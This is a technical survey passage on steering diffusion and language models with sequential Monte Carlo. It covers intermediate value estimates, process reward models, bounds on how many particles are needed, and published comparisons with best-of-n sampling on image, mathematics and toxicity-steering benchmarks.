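One way to score an unfinished output is to sample N completions from the model and average exp(λ × score) over them, where λ sets how strongly the score steers generation. This needs no extra training, and the estimate is correct on average for any N, but it can be very noisy when λ is large. If λ = 10, and 1 per cent of completions score 1 while the rest score 0, the true value is about 221. With four completions, there is a 96 per cent chance that all of them score 0, which gives an estimate of 1. If one of them scores 1, the estimate is about 5,500.

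Completions also take a lot of compute for language models. For a 500-token text with checkpoints after every 100 tokens, generating one completion at each of the four intermediate checkpoints adds 1,000 tokens per particle, which triples the number of tokens generated. Generating four completions at each checkpoint raises the total to nine times the original 500.

MDLM, a diffusion model for text, starts with every token masked and gradually reveals them. At any step it has a probability distribution for each masked position, so Singhal and colleagues filled all the masks at once by sampling from these distributions, which gave them a complete text to score. This takes very little computation, but each token is drawn independently of the others, so the text is rougher than the model would have produced by continuing normally.

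Their formula also differs slightly from the value function because it averages exp(r) and applies λ afterwards. The two match only at λ = 1, and their text experiments used λ = 10. In the example with scores of 0 and 2, the formula gives 1.43 and the value function gives 1.93. The final weights correct for this difference, but a small population may lose particles it would have kept using the true value.

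### A short lookahead

A quick, coarse completion is a middle option between a one-step guess and a full completion. Gourabathina and colleagues use this approach in their method, TRAILMIX, which runs four particles for 100 denoising steps and resamples after steps 10 and 80. At each checkpoint, it copies every particle, finishes the copy in eight large denoising steps, scores the resulting image and discards it. The original particle then continues from where it was.

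TRAILMIX also changes the steering strength, λ, during generation. At each checkpoint, it picks the smallest λ at which the weighted average of the preview scores reaches a target, set to 1 for ImageReward. If the previews already average above 1, it does little selection. If none of them reaches 1, it uses an approximate formula to choose a finite λ. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring image.

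The previews add little compute. Each denoising step evaluates the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, so four particles take 800 evaluations and the eight previews add 128. TRAILMIX makes 12 calls to the scoring model, compared with 24 for FK steering, because it has fewer checkpoints.

With Stable Diffusion 1.4, TRAILMIX passed 56.3 per cent of the GenEval tests and FK steering passed 53.0 per cent. With SDXL, they passed 69.4 and 61.4 per cent respectively. The difference was also large on RareBench, whose prompts describe unusual objects. GPT-4o rates each picture from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. For prompts with several objects, TRAILMIX scored 57.6 and FK steering 46.2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. With SDXL, they scored 69.0 and 60.0 respectively.

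TRAILMIX also differs from FK steering in its checkpoints and steering strength, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the preview. With everything else unchanged, replacing the eight-step preview with a one-step guess lowered the smaller model's GenEval result from 56.3 to 54.4. That attributes a little over half of the 3.3-point lead to the preview, but the estimate is uncertain. A sixteen-step preview should be closer to the finished image, yet it scored 55.6, below the eight-step preview, and a two-step preview scored 53.5, below the one-step guess. GenEval has 553 prompts, so a single result has a sampling error of about two points, although the shared starting noise makes comparisons somewhat more precise.

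The ranking test gives better evidence because it involves no resampling and compares both scores on the same images. At step 10, the eight-step preview ranked 62.2 per cent of the eventual GenEval successes in the top four, compared with 53.7 per cent for the current guess. On T2I-CompBench++, a larger set of prompts about objects' attributes, positions and numbers, the preview raised the share from 52.9 to 59.6 per cent. On RareBench, the gain at step 10 was smaller, from 51.6 to 54.9 per cent. By step 80, the two scores ranked the images about equally well on all three benchmarks, so a lookahead is most useful early, when the guess is blurred and a resampling mistake can discard a whole line of development.

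One sharper preview also seems better than several rough ones. For the same 928 network evaluations, one eight-step preview per particle scored 56.3 on GenEval, compared with 53.3 for two four-step previews and 54.6 for four two-step previews. Averaging reduces the noise in an estimate, but it can't restore details that none of the previews contains. An eight-step preview is also biased, since the full process might have produced a different image. Gourabathina and colleagues do not claim that TRAILMIX samples exactly from the tilted distribution.

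### Learning the value function

A trained network can replace the completions. Its cost comes mostly before generation, and afterwards each forecast takes a single call.

Singhal and colleagues give a regression objective for diffusion models. Take a real example x from a dataset, add noise to bring it to a random step t, and train a network a to minimise

(a(xₜ) − exp(r(x)))².

Many clean examples can lead to similar noisy states, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their exponentiated scores. That mean is the value function at λ = 1. For other strengths, exp(λr) replaces exp(r). Estimating the mean requires no samples from the model, because the model has learned to reverse the same noising process. If the model learned this imperfectly, the network's predictions still reflect how real data would continue, which may differ from what the model will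 produce.

Strong steering makes the regression difficult. With λ = 10 and scores between −2 and 2, the largest training target is e⁴⁰ times the smallest, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The squared error then depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring examples, so training does little to teach the network how the others differ.

For language models, Zhao and colleagues developed contrastive twist learning, which doesn't predict these numbers directly. It aims to learn twists ψₜ such that, at every length t, a partial text's base probability times its twist is proportional to how often outputs of the tilted distribution begin with that text. Training repeats the following steps.

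1. Generate a batch of complete texts, using the current twists to guide the sampling, and weight them by their true final scores. The weighted batch approximates the tilted distribution.
2. Cut each text off at every length t and keep its final weight. These beginnings are the positive examples.
3. Draw partial texts and weight them by the current twist instead of the final score. These are the negative examples.
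4. Adjust the network to raise log ψ on the positive examples and lower it on the negative ones.

When the two weighted sets agree, the adjustments cancel and the network stops changing. In the two-token model from the previous section, 40 per cent of outputs from the tilted distribution start with A and 60 per cent start with B. If both twists start at 1, the negative examples follow the base model, with 80 per cent A and 20 per cent B. With a step size of 1, the first update therefore lowers log ψ(A) by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and raises log ψ(B) by the same amount, which increases B's share of the twisted distribution from 20 to 36 per cent. The updates stop when that share reaches 60 per cent. ψ(B) is then six times ψ(A), which is the correct ratio of the values.

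These updates are meant to minimize the KL divergence from the true distribution of partial texts to the twisted one, summed over all lengths. In this direction, the divergence is large when the twist gives a very low weight to a beginning that often ends well. Zhao and colleagues chose it because resampling would permanently delete such a beginning.

The method needs some good texts to learn from. In one test, the target was stories that a classifier rated more than 99 per cent likely to be toxic, and drawing one by chance from the small TinyStories model could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Training still succeeded with the approximate positive examples from step 1. Without resampling, the base model generally produced no qualifying story. SMC with the learned twists came close to the target distribution but needed many particles. When the twists also guided the choice of each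 token, the same accuracy took orders of magnitude fewer samples, and resampling made no further difference, as theory predicts for perfect values.

How well the network learns depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the twist-guided sampler to its target. It was 1.11 for toxic stories and 0.55 for one-star product reviews, lower in both cases than with three other ways to train twists. One of these, based on reinforcement learning, trains each twist to match the average of the twists one token later, and scored 1.52 and 0.94. In a third task, where the model had to write 15 tokens that would lead naturally into a given ten-token ending, the divergence was 23.9, far from the target. Another method, which trains a classifier to tell target texts from base-model texts, did slightly better, at 20.3. These experiments all used short texts and small models, so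 they don't show how well a network can forecast the end of a long argument.

### Process reward models

In mathematics, the usual forecaster is a process reward model (PRM), a network that rates each step of a partial solution. Developers train it to predict labels for the steps of example solutions. Sometimes people mark each step as correct or incorrect. A cheaper way to label the steps is to have a language model complete the solution several times from each one and record how often it reaches the known answer.

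Labels from completions come close to a value function. FUDGE, one of the methods that Zhao and colleagues tested, follows the same recipe for ordinary text, with a classifier that reads a partial text and predicts whether the base model's completion will have a desired attribute. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the base model succeeds from the current step with probability q, then

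V = 1 + q(e^λ − 1).

This formula converts a well-calibrated PRM rating into a value. Using the rating itself as the intermediate score gives different weights. For example, if two partial solutions have success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25 and λ = 10, the first has twice the value of the second, but its exponentiated rating, exp(λq), is 12 times as large, so resampling would probably eliminate the second far too early.

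The labels can also be poor estimates of the chance of success from a given step. Human labels record whether a step is correct, but a correct step may not lead to a correct answer, and a model may repair a wrong one. When labels come from completions, the success rate depends on the model that wrote them, so it will differ for a stronger or weaker base model. Some developers label a step as good if any completion succeeds. With eight completions, a step from which the model has only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding would get that label 83 per cent of the time. A PRM trained this way will overestimate the chance of success, which is especially harmful with few particles.

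### Comparing scores on rare attributes

Singhal and colleagues tested several intermediate scores by steering two diffusion language models toward toxic text, which both rarely produce unsteered. For SSD-LM, they compared the score of the current guess with a learned score. To train the learned score, they added noise to 26,000 toxic and 26,000 non-toxic web texts, had the model guess the clean text, and fine-tuned the toxicity classifier to recognise from that guess whether the original was toxic. They used this classification task instead of the regression objective, and trained three such classifiers, each for a different range of steps. For MDLM, they compared 4 and 16 quick completions per particle. They checked the results with a second classifier that was not used for steering.

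| Model | Particles | Intermediate score | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM | 4 | Current guess | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| SSD-LM | 4 | Learned | 15.2% | 19.6% |
| SSD-LM | 8 | Current guess | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| SSD-LM | 8 | Learned | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| MDLM | 4 | 4 completions | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| MDLM | 4 | 16 completions | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| MDLM | 8 | 4 completions | 53.4% | 48.3% |
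| MDLM | 8 | 16 completions | 64.7% | 51.7% |

The better score helped in every comparison, but doubling the number of particles helped more. For MDLM, using eight particles with four completions each also required half as many calls to the toxicity classifier as using four particles with sixteen, but twice as much denoising.

With eight particles, going from 4 to 16 completions raised MDLM's toxicity rate by 11.3 points according to the steering classifier, but by only 3.4 points according to the held-out classifier. More completions make the forecasts more accurate, which brings the samples closer to what the steering classifier labels toxic, including the texts it mislabels.

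Singhal and colleagues used four particles to steer an image model toward one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the current guess as the intermediate score, the average probability of the requested class was 0.59 with the difference potential and 0.65 with the max potential. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it was 0.88 for both. That classifier also supplied the gradients that shifted each denoising step, so the improvement can't be attributed to better resampling alone. These results are also classifier probabilities, the same kind of quantity that the steering maximised, and there was no independent check.

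The five approaches compare as follows, with the extra calls counted per particle at each checkpoint.

| Intermediate score | Training needed | Extra calls | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current guess | None | 1 to the scoring model | Scores a blurred average of the possible endings |
| N completions | None | N completions, N to the scoring model | Misses rare good endings when N is small |
| Learned value function | A network for each score and base model | 1 to the network | Poor fit, or training texts unlike the model's own |
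| Process reward model | Step labels from people or completions | 1 to the PRM | Predicts correctness, or another model's success rate |
| Short lookahead | None | A few denoising steps, 1 to the scoring model | Relies on one coarse ending, which may not be typical |

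## How many particles are needed, and what goes wrong with too few?

SMC converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, even with poor intermediate scores. In practice, programs mostly use 4 to 32 particles. With so few, one unlucky resampling step can remove every partial output that would have ended well.

### Uneven weights and lost ancestors

Small differences in weight compound. If one particle's potentials are 10 per cent higher than another's at every step, its weight is about 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. Without resampling, one particle ends up with nearly all the weight, and the computation done for the others is wasted. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy and measure it with the effective sample size, ESS = 1 / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

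Suppose four unfinished images have scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the program weights each by exp(λ × score). At λ = 1, the weights are 0.35, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.16, and the effective sample size is 3.7. At λ = 10, the best image has 0.875 of the weight and the next has 0.118, so the effective sample size falls to 1.3.

Resampling makes the weights equal again by copying particles. If the program draws the new particles independently, the chance that any given two of them copy the same old particle is the sum of the squared weights, or 1/ESS. At λ = 10, that chance is 78 per cent, and in 59 per cent of runs all four new particles are copies of the best image. This fits the low variety that Singhal and colleagues measured at the same λ.

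Variety disappears even when all the weights are equal, because random draws miss some particles and repeat others. With N equally weighted particles, the chance that two of them have different ancestors k rounds earlier is (1 − 1/N)ᵏ, which is 4 per cent for 32 particles and 100 rounds. A program that resamples after every token will therefore finish with texts that differ near the end but nearly all share their opening words. Once no surviving particle has a different opening, later scores cannot correct a mistake in it.

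Systematic resampling removes some of this randomness. It uses one random number to position N evenly spaced markers along the line of cumulative weights, then copies each particle once for every marker that lands in its segment. If the weights are equal, it copies every particle exactly once, but a particle with nearly all the weight still gets nearly all the copies.

### A bound on the number of particles

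Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the gap between SMC's output distribution and its target when the number of particles is finite. They use total variation distance, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The bound depends on the number of steps H and two other quantities.

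Action-level coverage, C_act, is the largest factor by which the true value can rise in one step. It also equals the largest ratio of the ideal sampler's probability for a next step to the base model's. If C_act is 2, the base model proposes every step at least half as often as the ideal sampler would. In the two-token example, choosing B first raises the value from 2 to 6, so C_act is 3.

C_χ² measures how much errors in the intermediate scores distort the distribution of particles. Ideally, after each step, the particles follow a distribution P, in which each partial output's probability is proportional to its base probability times its true value. With estimated values, they follow a different distribution Q. The chi-square divergence is the average of P/Q over draws from P, minus 1, and C_χ² is its largest value at any step. It is large when some partial outputs are likely under P but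 unlikely under Q. If the score estimates B's value as 1.5 instead of 6, A and B have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 under Q, but 0.4 and 0.6 under P. The divergence is 0.4²/0.73 + 0.6²/0.27 − 1 = 0.54. Doubling every estimate at a step would not change the divergence, because Q depends only on the ratios between the estimates.

The bound is

distance ≤ √( H² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N ).

Random errors in an average over N particles shrink in proportion to 1/√N, which explains the N. Each of the H rounds adds another such error, and the proof sums them without relying on any cancellation. A large C_act means that the base model seldom proposes some steps that the target needs, so the few particles that find them carry large weights. A large C_χ² has the same effect on entire partial outputs rather than single steps, because a few particles must represent a large part of the target.

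To guarantee a distance of 0.1 in the two-token example, the formula requires 1,200 particles with the correct score for B and about 1,850 with the wrong one. The requirement grows quickly with length. For H = 100, C_act = 2 and perfect intermediate scores, C_χ² is zero and the calculation is

√(100² × 2 × 1 / N) = 0.1, so N = 20,000 / 0.01 = 2,000,000.

This is an upper bound on the error, so two million particles are enough but may be far more than necessary. With 32 particles, the bound is 25, which is uninformative for a distance that cannot exceed 1. Golowich and colleagues also report that the chi-square divergences in their experiments were much larger than the number of particles, yet SMC used the intermediate scores effectively.

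A few extreme errors can make the chi-square divergence infinite, so the paper gives a second version of the bound for that case. This version replaces C_χ² with a factor M and adds, for each step, the probability that a partial output drawn from P is at least M times as likely under P as under Q. An extreme error on one partial output in a thousand then adds only about 0.001 per step to the bound.

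### How many particles does a perfect score need?

Golowich and colleagues also prove that SMC can need many particles even when every intermediate score is right. In their example, the base model writes a string of digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and every 1 doubles the weight of the finished string. In the tilted distribution, each digit is therefore 1 with probability 2/3.

SMC produces slightly too few 1s. With four particles, if only one draws a 1, it has 2/5 of the total weight, or 40 per cent. If three draw a 1, each has 2/7, or 29 per cent. Each 1 therefore counts for less in rounds with more 1s. Averaged over all possible draws, each digit is 1 with probability 0.627 instead of 0.667. A string of 100 digits therefore averages 62.7 ones instead of 66.7, and the total variation distance from the target distribution is about 0.32.

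The error in this example is proportional to √H/N, so the number of particles must grow as √H to keep the error constant. For 100 digits, about 13 particles reduce the error to 0.1, whereas the general bound would require more than a million. The bound can therefore be very loose, although real tasks may well be harder than this example.

The error arises because the particles in a round compete for shares of one total. Golowich and colleagues avoid this with a variant called SMC with rejection sampling. To fill each place in the new population, the program picks an old particle at random, extends it by one step, and accepts the result with probability

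(estimated value after the step) / (η × estimated value before it).

If the program rejects a draw, it picks again. The constant η must be large enough to keep the acceptance probability from exceeding 1. In the string example, the program can accept every 1 and half of the 0s, so two thirds of the accepted digits are 1s for any number of particles. One particle is enough with perfect values, and a few are enough with nearly perfect values. If H = 100 and the chi-square divergence is 0.0001 at every step, the bound for this variant guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 with 100 particles. The rejected draws add computation, with up to about η attempts per accepted particle.

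Another remedy leaves SMC unchanged but sometimes discards a whole run. SMC's weights are correct on average across runs, but the program returns one output from each run regardless of its total weight. Golowich and colleagues instead keep the output with a probability proportional to the run's estimate of Z, and otherwise start again. Runs with many 1s have higher estimates, so their outputs are kept more often, which restores their share of the outputs. If every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of the true value, this method's error falls exponentially as N grows, and N needs to grow only slightly faster than H. VGB, which sometimes deletes its last token and tries again, has a similar guarantee, but it must make its model calls one after another, whereas SMC extends all its particles in parallel.

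Neither remedy removes the dependence on length when the scores are wrong. Golowich and colleagues prove this for every method that chooses its particles at each step without using scores from later steps. Even if the intermediate scores are never wrong by more than a factor of about 20, such a method cannot guarantee a good approximation for long outputs of H steps with only log H/(4 log log H) particles. This bound grows with H, so no fixed number of particles can give that guarantee at every length. The result has little direct bearing on practice, since the formula gives only 1.3 particles for an output of a million steps. The limit does not apply to methods that look ahead, but whether they need fewer particles is an open question.

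### Testing the theory on language models

Golowich and colleagues needed a task with known values to test whether coverage and closeness predict SMC's errors. They steered Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, from the texts it writes for one prompt toward the texts it writes for another. The exponentiated score of a text is its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first, and the same ratio for a partial text is its exact value. They could also sample the target directly by using the second prompt, and compare SMC's outputs with those samples.

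In one experiment, both prompts were the same request for a short story, such as a scene in which a dragon negotiates peace with the last human kingdom. The base model therefore already matched the target, and only the intermediate scores could cause errors. The researchers distorted these scores to favour another style, such as a news article, and let the distortion fade to zero by the last of the 64 tokens. They tried 50 styles, with 32 particles and 200 runs for each. SMC's outputs were further from the target when the style distorted the scores more.

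In another experiment, the researchers kept the scores exact and varied the coverage by making each style the target. Outputs were again further from the target when the two prompts' next-token probabilities differed more. The error also fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and SMC came closer to the target than best-of-n. These results agree with the direction of the theory's predictions, but they can't test its constants. The researchers used KL divergences in place of chi-square, because their estimates of it were too noisy, and in place of the worst-case C_act, because it was impossible to compute.

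The theory's predictions were less accurate on mathematics. Golowich and colleagues steered a small Qwen model on ten problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, using a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. They made the reward model's ratings sharper or flatter and estimated the chi-square divergence for each setting. Larger divergences often went with more correct answers, although the theory predicts worse outputs. The researchers measured correctness on a randomly chosen final particle, so picking the best particle at the end can't explain the result.

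They suggest this happens because sharper ratings remove more wrong solutions, along with some correct ones. Suppose half of the base model's correct solutions use algebra and half use geometry. If a PRM rejects every geometry solution, the chi-square divergence is infinite and SMC will miss half of the target, but every answer SMC returns can still be correct. The bound concerns how faithfully SMC reproduces the whole target distribution, which matters for estimating probabilities or preserving variety, but it is a poor guide when one correct answer is enough.

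### Overconfident step scores

Sharp ratings help only if they identify the right partial solutions to remove. In *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a process reward model (PRM) is overconfident early in generation. On 128 MATH-500 problems, the PRM's ratings of the first 1,000 tokens of a solution were consistently higher than the estimated chance that the full solution would be correct.

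The ratings differ widely even when the text still contains little evidence about the outcome. This makes the weights uneven and lowers the effective sample size, and SMC fills the population with copies of a few openings. If every rating were too high by the same amount, the particles' shares of the weight would not change. In these experiments, a higher effective sample size went with more correct answers. The method also never divides out the earlier ratings, so their errors remain in the target.

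Their remedy, entropic particle filtering, flattens the resampling weights when variety is low. It divides the ratings by a temperature before exponentiating them:

temperature = (N / ESS) × (1 − t/T),

where t is the current step and T the last one. In their experiments, the rule applied only during the first half of the steps and only when the effective sample size was at most half the number of particles. The temperature is therefore never below 1 while the rule is active. For the four images at λ = 10, applying it at the start would give a temperature of 3.1 and raise the effective sample size from 1.3 to 2.5. The best image would still be the likeliest to survive, but with 55 per cent of the weight instead of 87.5.

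Giannone and colleagues tested the method with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. They averaged the accuracies over these population sizes in several ways. The table gives the averages, in per cent, that give more weight to small populations and those that give more weight to large ones, for ordinary particle filtering (PF) and the entropic version (ePF).

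| Model | AIME year | PF, small | ePF, small | PF, large | ePF, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2024 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | 18.1 | 16.1 | 26.1 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2024 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2024 | 20.5 | 22.0 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2025 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2025 | 17.6 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 20.3 | 22.1 |
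| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 23.1 |

The paper describes the new method's advantage as greatest with few particles, but the gain is larger under the large-population average in all eight rows. Under the small-population average, the new method does worse in four of them. This is partly because, with two particles, the effective sample size can't fall below 1, which is already half the particle count, so the rule almost never starts the flattening. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so the smaller differences are weak evidence even after averaging over five runs.

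Entropic filtering needs a high token limit to outperform ordinary filtering. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B scored 18.9 per cent on AIME 2025 with entropic filtering and 20.0 per cent with ordinary filtering. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the scores were 38.9 and 26.6 per cent. Ordinary filtering tended to settle on short solutions, while entropic filtering also kept much longer ones. Part of its gain may therefore come from generating more text with the same number of particles.

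Giannone and colleagues also added a lookahead. Before resampling, the program generates one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's weight by the PRM's rating of that step, and then discards the step. With the lookahead, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over all population sizes, rose from 20.8 to 23.0 per cent, but each resampling required an extra generation step per particle.

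Flatter weights helped on AIME, while sharper ratings often helped on MATH-500, even though both papers used the same PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. However, entropic filtering flattens the weights only in the first half of a solution, and AIME solutions take many more steps than MATH-500 solutions. The two findings are compatible if the ratings are unreliable early in a solution and more reliable later, although neither paper tests this directly.

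### Better starting points

When good outputs are rare, a small population may start with no promising particles, and resampling can only copy existing ones. In a diffusion model, the starting noise influences the layout of the finished image. *Ψ-Sampler* (Yoon, Min and colleagues, 2025) therefore spends half of the computation on finding good starting noise.

Yoon and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves a sample through many small random changes. The program proposes a new noise pattern, partly guided by the gradient of the score, then accepts or rejects it based on the score of the model's guess at the final image. The accepted patterns gradually approach the distribution that steering should start from. In FLUX, their image model, the starting noise consists of 65,536 numbers, and standard versions of the method reject nearly every proposal unless the changes are tiny.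 They therefore use a version designed for very many dimensions, which allows larger changes. This approach requires a differentiable score and a usable guess at the final image from pure noise. FLUX can make such a guess because its developers trained it to generate in few steps.

One task was to place objects inside requested boxes. A detector not used for steering measured the overlap between requested and actual positions, where 1 is a perfect match. The twisted diffusion sampler scored 0.402 with 40 particles started at random. With 20 particles given better starting points and the same number of model calls, the score was 0.471.

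That advantage did not appear in a later comparison. Oh, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*, ran both methods on 50 layouts, and Ψ-Sampler scored 0.325 on the same kind of independent measure, against 0.348 for the randomly started particles. They attribute this to the search getting stuck. If a noise pattern already places two of four objects correctly, most small changes make the image worse, so the program rejects them and never reaches a pattern that places all four.

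Their remedy, parallel tempering, runs four searches at once with different steering strengths. The weakly steered searches are more likely to accept bad changes, so they explore more widely. At intervals, the program compares two neighbouring searches. If the more weakly steered search has the higher-scoring pattern, the two always swap patterns. Otherwise, they swap with a probability that falls as the difference in scores grows. These swaps give the strongly steered search good patterns it would not have reached alone, and its patterns become the starting particles.

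In a task that asked for a given number of objects, this reduced the average counting error to 1.34, from 2.41 with Ψ-Sampler. Running four separate searches at full strength and keeping the best gave 1.61, so the swaps seem to help beyond the extra searches. The benefit came from the harder prompts. On the simpler half, Ψ-Sampler had the lower error, 0.64 against 0.96. The same counting model guided the steering and measured these errors, so they are weaker evidence than an independent count would be.

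### Repeating the run

Particle Gibbs sampling uses extra computation to run SMC several times instead of enlarging the population. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text diffusion. The method first generates one complete output and stores every intermediate state. It then runs SMC with this stored path as one of the particles. Resampling may copy the stored path but never delete it. When the run ends, the method picks one of the finished paths at random as the new stored path and runs SMC again.

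The reference carries a complete solution from one run to the next, so each run does not start from scratch. In theory, the outputs converge to the tilted distribution as the number of runs grows, even with only two particles, but with few particles this may take very many runs.

Dang and colleagues steered a model toward toxic text to compare one run using many particles with several runs using fewer. One run with 64 particles succeeded 96.3 per cent of the time, and four runs with 16 particles succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time. With half the computation, the success rates were 90.3 per cent for one run with 32 particles, 93.6 per cent for two runs with 16 and 91.7 per cent for four runs with 8. Several runs therefore beat a single run at both levels of computation. With even less computation, a single run with as many particles as possible was usually best.

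Adding particles and adding runs both raised the success rate, but only adding particles made the text less natural, as measured by GPT-2 XL, a separate language model. This may be because the program returned the highest-scoring particle, so having more particles also meant stronger selection at the end.

### Better proposals

For each particle, nested SMC draws M candidate next steps, weights them by their estimated values, and keeps one with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the particle's own weight by the average weight of the M candidates, whereas SVDD does not carry a particle weight forward.

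In the two-token example, a single draw for the first token has a weight of 1 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. In a large population, the effective sample size is therefore 50 per cent of the number of particles. Averaging over four candidates raises it to 80 per cent, and averaging over 16 raises it to 94 per cent. A better proposal improves what Golowich and colleagues call action-level coverage, which approaches its ideal value of 1 when the estimated values are accurate. However, a better proposal does not make the estimates more accurate, and the program must score M candidates for every particle at every step.

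## Does scoring during generation beat the alternatives?

Most comparisons between SMC and best-of-n give both methods the same number of particles, for example four resampled outputs against four independent ones. SMC takes more computation per particle because it also scores every particle at each checkpoint. Singhal and colleagues timed their image experiments on a single GPU. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, four independent images took 15.6 seconds and four steered ones took 17.4 seconds. With SDXL, the times were 42.3 and 43.5 seconds. For these models, using equal numbers of particles comes close to using equal time. The difference can be much larger if the scoring model is as big as the generator or if the program scores after every step.

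### Images

Singhal and colleagues compared FK steering with best-of-n on four image models. Both methods used ImageReward as the score and kept the highest-scoring of four images.

| Model | GenEval, one image | GenEval, best-of-4 | GenEval, FK with 4 | ImageReward, best-of-4 | ImageReward, FK with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.800 | 0.927 |
| SD 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.737 | 0.898 |
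| SD 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | 0.888 | 1.006 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 1.236 | 1.298 |

FK steering won every comparison, but best-of-4 alone produced 77 to 97 per cent of the improvement in GenEval. The remaining differences of 0.3 to 2.2 points are about as large as the sampling error of a benchmark with 553 prompts. The gains in ImageReward are clearer, but both methods were maximising that score.

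When the user keeps only the best image, resampling helps by raising the average score but hurts by making the images more alike, because the best of several similar images is only slightly better than their average. With λ = 10 and checkpoints spread from step 20 to step 80, steering raised the mean ImageReward on SDXL from 0.87 to 1.21 and the highest of four from 1.24 to 1.30. With all the intermediate checkpoints in the first 30 steps, the mean was 1.03 and the highest was 1.19, below the 1.24 from best-of-4. An appendix gives six more results, across three models, with weaker steering, earlier checkpoints or both. In all six, the steered images had a higher mean but a lower maximum than independent ones.

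Another alternative is to use a larger model. Singhal and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion 2.1 with steering gives better results than SDXL without it, and takes 9.1 seconds instead of 11.5. However, the 9.1 seconds was on two processors, and steering took 17.4 seconds on one. The steered model scored higher on GenEval (0.629 against 0.557), but SDXL scored higher on HPS, a second model of human preferences (0.289 against 0.268).

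In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran FK steering and best-of-n and found that best-of-n was usually better. They used 100 denoising steps, ImageReward as the score and three random seeds.

| Model | Images | ImageReward, best-of-n | ImageReward, FK | GenEval, best-of-n | GenEval, FK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
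| SD 1.5 | 4 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 0.599 | 0.553 |
| SD 1.5 | 8 | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.670 | 0.630 |
| SDXL | 4 | 1.094 | 1.076 | 0.732 | 0.665 |
| SDXL | 8 | 1.195 | 1.238 | 0.811 | 0.723 |

The settings may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues don't state which potential or steering strength they used for FK steering on images. Their own method used the difference potential, and if they used it for FK steering too, they left out the max potential, which had worked best in the original experiments. They report GenEval results as the number of "correct prompts", but don't say whether one correct image among several is enough. If so, the count favours best-of-n because its images are more varied. The two papers' GenEval results therefore aren't directly comparable. The papers also disagree on ImageReward for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four images, where FK steering is 0.16 ahead in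 one and 0.03 behind in the other.

### Learning from a first round

TRI-TSMC, Wang and colleagues' method, uses half its image budget to improve the proposal for the other half. It first runs SMC with four particles and records each particle's path and weight. A small network then learns to shift the noise the sampler adds at each denoising step, so that paths like the high-weight ones become more likely. Finally, TRI-TSMC runs SMC again with the shifted steps and adjusts the weights for the change of proposal.

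Because there are only four paths to learn from, one with a large weight could dominate the training. The method therefore raises every weight to a power τ between 0 and 1 before training. At τ = 0.5, for example, weights of 1 and 9 become 1 and 3. The method sets τ so that the reweighted paths stay within a fixed KL divergence of the old ones. The limit was 0.05 for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

TRI-TSMC reached an ImageReward of 0.979 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 0.945 for best-of-8 and 0.930 for FK steering with eight particles. It also scored highest on SDXL, at 1.275. All three methods generate eight images, but that count excludes the 200 updates TRI-TSMC uses to train its network. On GenEval, TRI-TSMC scored lower than best-of-8, with 0.601 against 0.670 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.660 against 0.811 on SDXL.

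### Text

Singhal and colleagues steered text diffusion models toward fluency with three scores. Two were based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. One used GPT-2, and the other used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. The third score came from a classifier that rates whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They measured the perplexity of the generated text with GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2.

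| Model | Score used | Measure | FK with 4 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM | GPT-2 | Perplexity | 11.0 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| SSD-LM | Trigram | Perplexity | 14.1 | 15.9 | 13.9 |
| SSD-LM | Acceptability | Acceptable, % | 95.7 | 93.8 | 97.2 |
| MDLM | GPT-2 | Perplexity | 49.0 | 55.5 | 46.9 |
| MDLM | Trigram | Perplexity | 40.3 | 52.1 | 45.9 |
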